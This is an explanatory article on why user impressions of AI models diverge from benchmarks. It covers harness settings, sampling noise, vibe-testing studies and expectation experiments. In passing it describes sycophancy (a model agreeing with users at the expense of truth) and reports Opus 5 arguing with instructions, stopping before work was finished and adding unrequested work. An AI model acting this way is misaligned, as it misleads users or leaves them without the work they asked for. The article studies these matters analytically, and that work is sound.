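# How users judge the quality of AI models, and why taste is hard to evaluate

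## What a user is judging when judging a model

The AI models that most people use are large language models, programs that turn a written request into an answer, a document or working code. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI release new ones every few months, and both testers and users judge them. Testers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Users try each model on whatever they are doing, form an opinion and often post it online. Their opinions often differ from the benchmark results.

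Opinions of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, differed widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, a set of software engineering and other technical tasks, at a lower cost per task. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper and Parrott (2026) wrote that during its first week at their company, Every, the model argued with instructions, stopped before the work was finished and worked badly with the add-ons the company already used. They called it "a hard model to love". In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, the blogger thezvi reviewed dozens of benchmarks and user comments and found very good scores, but also an unusually large number of people who strongly disliked talking to the model. Other users in the same collection had already switched to it from Fable 5, Anthropic's more expensive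 model.

Disagreements like this raise three questions. The first is whether a user's impression of a model matches how well the model performs for that user. The second is whether anyone can score the qualities that users value but tests measure poorly, such as understanding an unclear request or having taste, the ability to tell better from worse when no rule decides. The third is how far to trust a community's view, formed from thousands of impressions, that a model is good or has got worse. The answers depend on what the user was using, which always includes more than the model.

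### The served system

A user interacts with a served system, which is a model together with the software around it, its settings and the computers it runs on. That software, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, context, memory and tools.

A model's core is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold everything the model has learned. A particular set of weights released under a name is a model version. When a model seems to have got worse, the weights are probably the part least likely to have changed, though people tend to suspect them. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it does not alter a released model's weights without changing the version number. Even so, one name can cover several sets of weights. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a "router"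 sent each request to one of several variants, some weaker and cheaper than others, and that many users thought they were using a single model. Opus 5 is a milder case. If its safety filters flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers by default.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at several effort settings on a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. With the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. Two people discussing "Astra", one who used it at low effort and one at the maximum, would be judging systems whose scores differ more than threefold. More effort doesn't always raise the score. With effort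 set to "none", the model scored 35.2%, twice its result at low. thezvi reports that Opus 5 lost points at higher effort on one coding benchmark because it did extra work nobody had asked for.

The company also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. thezvi puts the one for Opus 5 at 200,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Developers who use the API, which lets other software connect to the model, supply their own instructions, so they are using a different system. One user whom thezvi quotes found Opus 5 friendly and relaxed through the API, and suspected that something odd was going on with the system prompt in Anthropic's apps. This is one person's hunch, but it is plausible.

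Context management is harder for a user to see. A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness controls how much of the earlier conversation and the model's earlier reasoning goes back in each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces a poor result to context management. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

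OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found the same effect in its own tests. Under a harness that preserves reasoning this way, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort. So the effect of one layer depends on another. Effort changed the score by 45 points under one harness and by about three under the other, partly because scores so close to 100% have little room to vary.

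Finally, users are judging the computers and the software that runs the weights on them to produce answers, a process called inference. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and a fault on one platform may not appear on the others. According to Willison, a botched update to the inference software made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025. InfoQ (2025) describes a separate routing error that affected 16% of requests to another model, Sonnet 4, in its worst hour. Most users had no problem during that hour but a sizeable minority did, so honest reports on "Sonnet 4" could have conflicted. Users often suspect companies of secretly serving a weaker model at busy times. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

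Everything except the weights can change while a model's name stays the same, and companies make such changes for ordinary reasons like speed and cost. Days after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced changes to make it "more efficient across the board" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimisations at every major layer, including inference. Making a model more efficient can, but need not, make its answers worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how changes to effort, context handling and the system prompt made its coding tool worse in spring 2026, although the model names stayed the same.

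This helps explain the quarrel over Opus 5. Anthropic ran Frontier-Bench with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, and used Opus 4.8 for requests that safety filters blocked. Every's staff used the model in workflows they had built around other models. According to thezvi, they got better results when they started from scratch, and saw fewer of the annoying habits at medium or low effort. The test scores and the complaints therefore came from two different served systems that used the same weights.

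### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Even if every layer stayed the same, the answers would vary. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, often after adjusting them. Asked to name a bakery, a model might give one name a 30% chance and another 20%. The model computes each later token from the text so far, including the name that was picked, so two answers that differ at the fourth word can end up recommending different things. A model working as an agent, running commands and editing files over an hour, makes thousands of these random picks, and one early guess about where a bug is can determine the course of the work.

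Always taking the most probable token removes most of this variation, but not all. The computers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how they round their arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

Someone who tries each model once can easily pick the worse one. Suppose that on a certain kind of job model A succeeds 70% of the time and model B 60%. The chance that A succeeds and B fails is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. The chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, and otherwise the two tie. So among users who see a difference, about 39% see B win. Even with five tries each, B comes out ahead about a quarter of the time and ties about another quarter. With *n* tries of each model, the standard error of the difference between their success rates (its typical chance variation) is √((0.7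 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)/*n*). It takes about 180 tries of each model for a ten-point gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

Ordinary users judge a model from a few vivid episodes; they don't run the same job 180 times on two models. As thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, people "draw global conclusions from local data". Benchmark results are steadier because they cover many tasks and often repeat each one; Anthropic's Frontier-Bench figures average five attempts per task. Steadiness can also be part of a model's quality. In Anthropic's announcement, the app-building company Lovable, an early customer, praised Opus 5 for varying far less from run to run. This is a testimonial in a sales document, but the point is sound, because of two models with the same average, the one that fails unpredictably is harder to work with.

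### Four meanings of quality

When people call a model good, they may mean that it scores well on a benchmark, succeeds at their own task, leaves them satisfied with the exchange, or benefits them in the long run. These often go together, but a model can do well on one and poorly on another, as a hypothetical case shows.

The bookkeeper of a small charity gives two models a spreadsheet of donations and asks whether the charity can afford another member of staff next year. Model A beats model B by ten points on a benchmark of financial questions. The spreadsheet mixes euros and dollars in one column. A adds them up as if they were the same currency and answers with a confident yes, an attractive forecast and a chart. B points out the mixed currencies, asks which exchange rate to use, and then answers no, with a plain table. The bookkeeper finds B fussy, enjoys using A, and rates A higher.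 A therefore scores better on both the benchmark and user satisfaction, even though B did the task better. B's answer is also better for the charity in the long run if it prevents the charity from hiring someone it would later have to dismiss.

A model can also succeed at a task without benefiting the user in the long run. If B had produced a correct forecast every month for two years, the bookkeeper might have lost the ability to notice a wrong one.

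Users do not see the four equally well. They know at once whether they are satisfied. They can quickly see whether a task succeeded when code either runs or crashes, but they often cannot check a contract clause or a medical explanation. The long-run benefit may take months to appear, and by then few people could trace it to a particular model. A user's rating therefore tends to reflect what is visible first. This gives an advantage to sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, which raises satisfaction but can lower both task success and long-run benefit.

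### What a benchmark needs

A benchmark leaves out differences between individual users so that models can be compared fairly. A fair comparison requires the same tasks for every model, an answer key or another scoring rule, and conditions that others can repeat.

ARC-AGI-3 has all of these. Its tasks are a fixed collection of games, some public for practice and others held back so that developers can't train on them. To set a human baseline for scoring, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. It compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median number those people needed to finish it. ARC Prize also publishes its testing code and labels each result with the harness used.

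The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical questions, thezvi reports raw scores of 73.4% for Opus 5 and 70.3% for Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model. With a penalty for long answers, Mythos 5 leads 66% to 60%. Both rules are reasonable, because a doctor between patients may well want long answers penalized and a researcher may not.

Errors raise the same difficulty. In its own tests, Anthropic found Opus 5 more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but slightly more prone to hallucinate, or state false facts as true. Both can be true if the newer model declines to answer less often. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the old model gets 60 right and 10 wrong and declines 30, while the new one gets 72 right and 18 wrong and declines 10. The new model leads by 12 if only right answers count, but the old one leads 40 to 36 if each right answer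 earns one point and each wrong answer loses two.

A score is hardest to repeat when the model has changed but kept its name. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC benchmark. OpenAI later confirmed that the public o3 was a different version, according to a note added to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Harnesses cause a similar problem. The Decoder quotes François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, as accepting that companies may use their own general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Readers need those details to interpret any headline figure. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 only with the provider's own set-up, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

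A benchmark that meets every requirement still covers only work that fits those requirements. ARC Prize describes its ARC-AGI-3 games as closed-ended, with fixed mechanics and goals, unlike the real world. Much of what people ask of a model has no fixed goal or answer key. Many users therefore rely on vibe-testing, which means judging a model informally with their own prompts and criteria. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and 86% said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

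## How users test models for themselves

Itzhak and colleagues asked their volunteers how they vibe-test models and collected 40 published model comparisons. They then built an automated imitation of vibe-testing to see whether its winners would differ from a benchmark's.

Of the volunteers, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model and another 14% weren't sure. About three quarters try tasks from their own work, and two thirds compare models side by side. Nearly half check the tone or personality, and 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handles them. Only 39% usually run the same prompt again to check that the answer is consistent. When they judge an answer, 92% look at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well it fits their work. Vibe-testers therefore care about accuracy as much as benchmark designers do, but they also care about other qualities.

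Although 86% of the volunteers had used a model that felt different from its scores, this doesn't show that such mismatches are common. The question was whether this had ever happened, and anyone who tries a dozen models will probably say yes even if benchmarks are mostly right. The volunteers also rated how closely their impressions match published results, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 4.3, and nobody chose 1 or 7. The volunteers were an unusual group who answered posts on X and Reddit. Of them, 92% use AI every day, and 47% called themselves experts in it.

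The published comparisons were 20 YouTube reviews, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. Two AI models, which the researchers had chosen by vibe-testing, extracted each passage in which someone subjectively judged a model on a specific task. The researchers then checked the results. They picked the 40 sources for variety, so the collection gives a good idea of the kinds of test people run but not of how common each kind is.

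From this, the researchers define vibe-testing as a practice in which users adapt both what they test and how they judge the answer. They list seven "input dimensions" for what users test and eleven "output dimensions" for how users judge the answer. These are the main ones, with examples.

| Part | Dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the user tests | Real-world context | A bug in the user's own project instead of a textbook exercise |
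| | Audience or role | "Explain this to a beginner" |
| | Vagueness | "Make this better", with no hint of how |
| | Constraints | "Use exactly three analogies" |
| | Reference material | Pasting in a contract, or relying on what the model knows |
| How the user judges | Correctness | The code runs |
| | Clarity | The steps are easy to follow |
| | Cognitive load | Too many new ideas arrive at once |
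| | Workflow fit | The user can paste the answer straight into a project |
| | Friction | The model keeps ignoring an instruction |
| | Reliability | A second run gives an equally good answer |

### An automated vibe-test

The automated version starts from a short description of a user. The "beginner" is an undergraduate with little Python experience who wants clear, well-explained code. The "advanced developer" wants efficient solutions with minimal guidance. An AI model turns each description into a profile of what the user tends to ask for and how much they care, on a scale of 1 to 5, about each of seven qualities, such as clarity and workflow fit.

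Next, GPT-5.1 rewrites benchmark problems as that user might phrase them. In one original problem, the task is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. In the beginner's version, the student also needs something to copy into a notebook, with a short explanation before each block of code and a few small experiments to try afterwards. In the developer's version, the user wants only the final code and a very brief note. The same function would solve all the versions.

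Two models then answer, and the pipeline runs the benchmark's own tests on both answers. If only one passes, it wins. Otherwise, AI judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on each of the seven qualities, and the pipeline combines their verdicts using the weights in the profile. Each judge sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, because AI judges can favour an answer because of its position.

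The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on 100 short Python problems.

| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Personalised | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Control rewrite | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

For each original prompt, the judges compare the same two answers for every profile, but GPT-5.1 wins 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the developer. Both models pass the tests on about 94% of these problems, so the judges are mostly choosing between presentation styles. GPT-5.1 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. Giving all seven qualities equal weight hardly changes the result (4% and 91%), so the reversal comes mainly from the judges' idea of what suits each user.

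Personalised prompts narrow the gap between the models' default habits. When the beginner asks for explanations, GPT-5.1 provides them, and its win rate rises to 0.77. For the developer, its win rate falls to 0.58, probably because the smaller model can also be brief when asked. The effect depends on which models are compared. For the beginner, personalisation raises GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o from 0.09 to 0.94, but makes no difference between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

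Models can react to small changes in a prompt, so any rewording might have changed the results. The control rewrites test this by changing the wording neutrally, for instance by adding "Perform the following task:", without including anything about the user. GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner stayed at 0.06, so rewording alone can't explain the shift. The controls don't show which part of the personalised prompts matters, because those prompts are also longer, add constraints and request a particular style. In a further test, the researchers added only one to three words, such as "simple" before "function". The win rate rose to 0.16, although most of these prompts were shorter than the controls. Length alone therefore can't explain the shift either, but a few personal words produce only a small part of it.

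The bigger weakness is that AI judges stand in for the users. Six graduate students checked a sample of the verdicts. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on original prompts but only 50% on personalised ones, where they agreed with each other only 40% of the time. That sample had just eight comparisons, and the students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them. Like the AI judges, they were also imagining someone else's needs. Still, no human evidence yet supports the 0.77.

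GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were also among the judges that compared them. Without their votes, the beginner's figure is 0.72 and the developer's drops from 0.58 to 0.40. When Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, the beginner's figure reached only 0.40, so the preferred model no longer changed. Itzhak and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-5.1 wasn't a judge that time, but that can't fully explain it, since the earlier figure was 0.72 even without GPT-5.1's vote. The direction of the shift seems reliable, but its size depends on who writes the prompts and who judges.

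All of this concerns single requests for short pieces of code. Someone who works with a model for an afternoon, correcting it and changing the plan, tests it differently.

### When two users rightly disagree

The basic idea works without AI judges. Suppose a student and a developer each ask two models for the binary-digit function, and both models answer correctly. Model S gives six lines of code, and Model L gives the same code with a page of explanation. The two users agree that S deserves 2 out of 10 for explanation and 9 for ease of use, and that L deserves 9 for explanation and 4 for ease of use.

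The student gives explanation a weight of 5 and ease of use a weight of 2. S, rated 2 for explanation and 9 for ease of use, gets 5 × 2 + 2 × 9 = 28 points. L, rated 9 and 4, gets 5 × 9 + 2 × 4 = 53. The developer's weights are 1 and 5, so S gets 47 and L gets 29. Neither user has made a mistake, and more testing wouldn't make them agree. A leaderboard that added up their scores would put L first, 82 to 75, even though S suits the developer better. If the student preferred L because its long explanation made faulty code look right, the student would be wrong about the answer, and a test could correct that.

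*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines a "vibe" as any axis on which people can see two texts differ, such as formal to friendly. In its system, one AI model reads pairs of answers and proposes axes, and two other models act as judges, scoring each pair on those axes. The system keeps an axis if the judges agree reasonably well and their scores separate the two models being compared. The researchers applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. They compared Meta's Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Those two models had beaten Llama on traditional benchmarks but were about as popular with voters. The researchers found that Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier, and commented less on ethics.

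These traits identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted which answer the voter preferred only 61% of the time, where guessing would get about 50%. Voters tended to prefer answers with humour and expressive emotion in writing tasks, but not in science and coding, where those traits were linked to losing votes. These are correlations, as Dunlap and colleagues point out, and an accurate answer may simply seem more engaging.

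Individual voters are harder to study. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 frequent Arena voters. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 using one standard ranking method and 0.04 using another, where 1 would mean identical order. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most users. But some of these voters had cast only 25 votes, so they had seen each model two or three times on average. Chance could explain much of the divergence, and the fact that the two methods gave such different results from the same votes is also a reason for caution.

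### What informal tests catch and what they miss

Users can test for qualities that few benchmarks measure. One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* describes asking several models, ten times each, to rate a dubious business idea, guacamole delivery by drone, on a scale of 1 to 10. Individual models were quite consistent, but some were enthusiastic and others sceptical. The question has no answer key, but anyone who relies on a model for business advice would want to know which way it leans. A short writing exercise exposed other differences. For example, one model lost count of the words its character had left to speak.

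The drone test is more careful than most because it uses ten repeats. A typical vibe-test involves only a few tries, far too few to tell two similar models apart. The tester also usually knows which model is answering, which can bias their judgment.

Users also change their criteria as they test. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that developers grading AI outputs kept revising their criteria as they read. The paper calls this criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar behaviour among subject experts and lay users, and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) still treats it as the normal way people find out what they want. Vibe-testing is therefore a good way for users to discover their criteria, but the drift can make comparisons between models unfair. A user who tries model A first may judge model B by criteria they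 thought of only after seeing A's mistakes. Rechecking A's answers against the final criteria would help, though few users are likely to do it.

The result of a single trick question can also depend on the instructions given with it. In a popular example from early 2026, a user wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 of the 53 recommended walking on the first try. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested the question 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no other instructions, and the model failed every time. When instructed to set out the situation and the task before answering, it passed 85% of the time.

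*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the later Sonnet 4.6 passed 100 times out of 100 with the same kind of instructions. When those instructions were part of a longer system prompt, like those in commercial products, it passed between 0 and 6 of 20 tries. Two people could therefore honestly post opposite results for the same model.

### Favourite test prompts

Some users put the same request to every new model. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 18% of respondents had a "golden prompt" that they always used, while about half improvised. A fixed prompt makes it easier to compare a new model with older ones until the task becomes too easy for new models, as has already happened with One Useful Thing's regular request for an otter on a plane.

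The most famous such prompt is Willison's "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a drawing written as code. Willison chose the prompt partly because such files were unlikely to be in the training data already (*Pelicans on a bicycle*, 2024). The test began as a joke, but for a long time more useful models tended to draw better pelicans. This stopped being true in April 2026, when Willison (2026) compared two models released on the same day. Willison preferred the drawing by a small Qwen model to the one by Opus 4.7, but very much doubted that the Qwen model was more useful. Willison was suspicious of the result and used up a secret backup prompt, a flamingo on a unicycle, and Qwen won again.

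AI companies know the pelican prompt is famous, which gives them an obvious reason to train for it. In February 2026, Willison noted that Google's Jeff Dean had promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro with a video of a pelican on a bicycle, alongside a frog on a penny-farthing and other animals. *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) suggests trying other animals on other vehicles, since a model trained for the one prompt would do noticeably worse on the rest.

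*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tested this properly. Seven models drew each combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, and an AI judge scored the 1,008 drawings. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations by score. Because some combinations are harder to draw than others, Castillo also checked whether any model drew pelicans on bicycles better than its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles would predict. None did by more than chance could explain. The margins of error were wide, about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, so a small boost could have gone unnoticed. The test would also not detect whether a company had trained its model to draw all sorts of animals on vehicles, because all the drawings would improve together.

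A model may reproduce the published answer to a riddle or logic puzzle even if nobody trained it for the test. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles with questions that sound like riddles but have literal answers. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the imitations. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could complete it almost word for word, and the models that did this most often also scored best on the genuine riddles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes a similar failure with 25 classic puzzles. Leading models solved the originals almost perfectly but often gave the original solution to altered versions where it was wrong. Someone who tests a new model with a famous puzzle may therefore be testing its memory, and can check by changing a detail so that the answer is different.

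## How expectations change ratings

Many people who vibe-test a model have already seen its launch post or benchmark scores, or heard what colleagues think of it, so their ratings depend partly on what they expected. Comparing ratings of two models can't show how large this effect is, because both the names and the answers differ. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect by giving people the same model under different descriptions.

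### The same models under different descriptions

The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. They first read a web page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of others in its family. A third of the participants read about the model they would actually use. Another third read about a stronger model, so the page oversold theirs. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might have read about GPT-5. The rest read about a weaker model, so the page undersold theirs.

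Everyone then did three tasks, spending at least five minutes on each. They prompted the model to produce an image as close as possible to a target picture, wrote a message applying for a job selling office furniture, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials. For CRTW, "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" scored well and "Cat Rabbit Turtle Watermelon" did not.

Participants rated the model before and after the session on two scales. A 1-to-5 scale measured usefulness and ease of use, and a 1-to-7 scale measured perceived intelligence using pairs of adjectives such as "foolish" and "sensible". These are the average ratings before use.

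| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap of 0.67 points in perceived intelligence is about two thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much ratings vary. Most of the gap comes from the undersold group. People given an accurate description expected almost as much as people given an inflated one.

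After the session, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen. Ratings also fell slightly among people who had read an accurate description. Morabito and colleagues write that the gap narrowed but didn't close. They don't give the average ratings after use, so the paper doesn't show how much of the gap remained.

GPT-5 graded the finished work. Each step up within a model family, from weakest to middle or from middle to strongest, raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations. The difference was clear for the messages and the initials but not for the images. The description had no statistically significant effect on the grade.

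The groups did behave differently on the initials task. People in the oversold group sent more messages, and their messages were shorter and closer together, as if they kept trying to get the answer they had been led to expect. People in the undersold group sent fewer, longer messages and built on the model's suggestions more often.

### Why impressions changed

In expectation-disconfirmation theory, which Richard Oliver set out in consumer research in 1980, satisfaction depends on what people expected and on disconfirmation, the difference between that and what they feel they got. In a simple version, satisfaction is *aE* + *b*(*P* − *E*), where *E* is the expectation, *P* is the performance as the user perceives it, and *a* and *b* are weights. This equals *bP* + (*a* − *b*)*E*. If *a* is larger than *b*, raising expectations makes people more satisfied even when the product disappoints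 them. If *b* is larger, a more modest description would have left them happier.

Suppose two users both think a model performed at 5, but one expected 6 and the other expected 4. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the disappointed user gives a rating of 3.3 and the pleasantly surprised user gives 2.7. With the weights swapped, the disappointed user gives 1.2 and the surprised user gives 1.8. The disappointment is the same in both cases, so knowing which user was disappointed isn't enough to predict who will give the higher rating.

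Morabito and colleagues separately tested whether three things were associated with a change in people's impression of the model. These were the graded quality of the work, whether people felt more confident about doing the tasks with the model than before, and whether they said the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
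|---|---|---|
| Graded quality | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |

These numbers are standardised regression coefficients (β). A coefficient of 0.47 means that when people score one standard deviation higher on the predictor, their change in impression is on average 0.47 standard deviations higher. With only one predictor, the coefficient equals the correlation, and its square is the share of the variation that the predictor accounts for. Expectations met therefore accounts for 22% to 25% of the variation in how impressions changed. Neither coefficient for graded quality differs significantly from zero.

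The link between met expectations and ratings is partly built into the questions. Someone who expected little and got a lot will say that the model exceeded expectations and will also rate it higher, because both answers reflect the same surprise. Morabito and colleagues reply that the questions used different scales and came at different times. This reduces the overlap, but the same person was answering about the same model within an hour or so. The coefficients also don't show the direction of influence, such as whether feeling confident makes people like a model more or liking it makes them feel confident.

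A description can predict how much ratings change without affecting the final ratings. If the oversold and undersold groups had both finished at 5.10 for perceived intelligence, the oversold group would have fallen by 0.36 and the undersold group risen by 0.31, even though the description had no effect on their final ratings. After allowing for the true model, Morabito and colleagues found that ratings rose more the more the page had undersold it. They would have found the same if everyone had forgotten the page, so only the ratings after use can show a lasting effect.

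The paper doesn't break those ratings down by model, so we can't see directly whether the better models ended up with higher scores. The researchers paired every model with every description in its family equally often, so people's starting ratings should have had little to do with the quality of the work they later produced. If better work had raised final ratings much, it should also have raised the change from starting to final rating, but it barely did. This is a reason to suspect that quality affected opinions only weakly, though it is less direct evidence than each model's average final rating would be.

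### What the experiment can support

The three groups didn't use the same mix of models. The strongest model in a family can't be oversold, because there is no stronger one to show, and the weakest can't be undersold. Two thirds of the oversold group therefore used the weakest model in a family and none used the strongest, while two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest and none used the weakest. The analysis of graded quality accounts for this difference, but the simple comparisons between groups, including those of how people wrote their prompts, don't. People in the oversold group may have kept retrying partly because most of them had a weak model.

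The description of the procedure puts the first questionnaires before the web page. If that order is right, the page couldn't have caused the gap in first impressions. But it is probably a drafting error, because in the rest of the paper the page comes first, and chance alone would produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence only about once in a thousand experiments.

The use of GPT-5 as the grader is a more serious weakness. Three people marked a sample of the work, and GPT-5's grades had an average correlation of 0.30 with their combined marks. Morabito and colleagues point out that the people agreed with each other no better than that. But averaging three people's marks removes some of the noise, so a fourth person with similar judgement should have a correlation of about 0.4 with the combined marks. GPT-5 agreed well with people on the images (0.58) but poorly on the messages (0.17)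 and initials (0.16). It also agreed with them less about work done with OpenAI's models than about work done with Claude.

Noisy grades make real relationships look weaker. Suppose the grades correlate at 0.5 with the quality that users notice, and this quality correlates at 0.3 with the change in their impressions. The grades would then correlate with the change in impressions at only about 0.15, just too small to be statistically significant with 162 people. So the experiment makes it unlikely that quality had a strong effect on the change in impressions, but a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

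The same caution applies to the claim that descriptions don't affect the quality of the work. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 standard deviations worse to 0.8 better for the oversold group than for the undersold group. An effect at the upper end would be nearly as large as the benefit of moving from the weakest model to the strongest.

Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. This hardly matters for the strongest results, with p-values below 0.001, but the gap in first impressions of usefulness (p = 0.029) would not be significant after a strict correction for the six comparisons made between groups before use. They also recorded 17 measures of behaviour on each of three tasks, and if they had compared the groups on all 51, two or three significant differences would be expected by chance. Behaviour differed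 most on the initials task, which always came last, so the larger difference could be due to the task's open-endedness or to the time participants had already spent with the model.

The experiment used models that are old by late 2026, and the session was short. Most people who argue online about a new model have used it for days on work they care about, so they have had more chances to notice what it gets wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a description shapes people's first opinion, but weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts. It doesn't support the paper's broader claim that ratings reflect expectations at least as much as the model itself. That would require comparing how much each affects final ratings.

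### Developers who felt faster

Longer experience doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken impression. The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In the study, 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

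Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed them only slightly, but the 20% saving they believed in is far outside that range.

The developers had recorded their own time on each task, and those records showed the slowdown. They went wrong in estimating how much time AI saved, because they did each task only once and had to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Prior expectations may well have influenced that guess, but the trial can't prove it, because the researchers did not vary what the developers expected. Working with AI might also have felt less tiring, which could have made it seem faster.

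*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average. Because each task was done only once, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. A developer who remembers AI saving an afternoon on a particular bug could therefore be right, even though AI slowed work on average.

Lijo also tested how trust affects checking, using an AI reviewer that checked short business reports against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each report and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. People may behave differently, but someone who has heard that a model is excellent may check its work less, finish sooner and be pleased with it, while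 passing its mistakes on to someone else.

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools, did not find the slowdown reported earlier that year. In the results, published in February (METR, 2026), ten developers from the original trial needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

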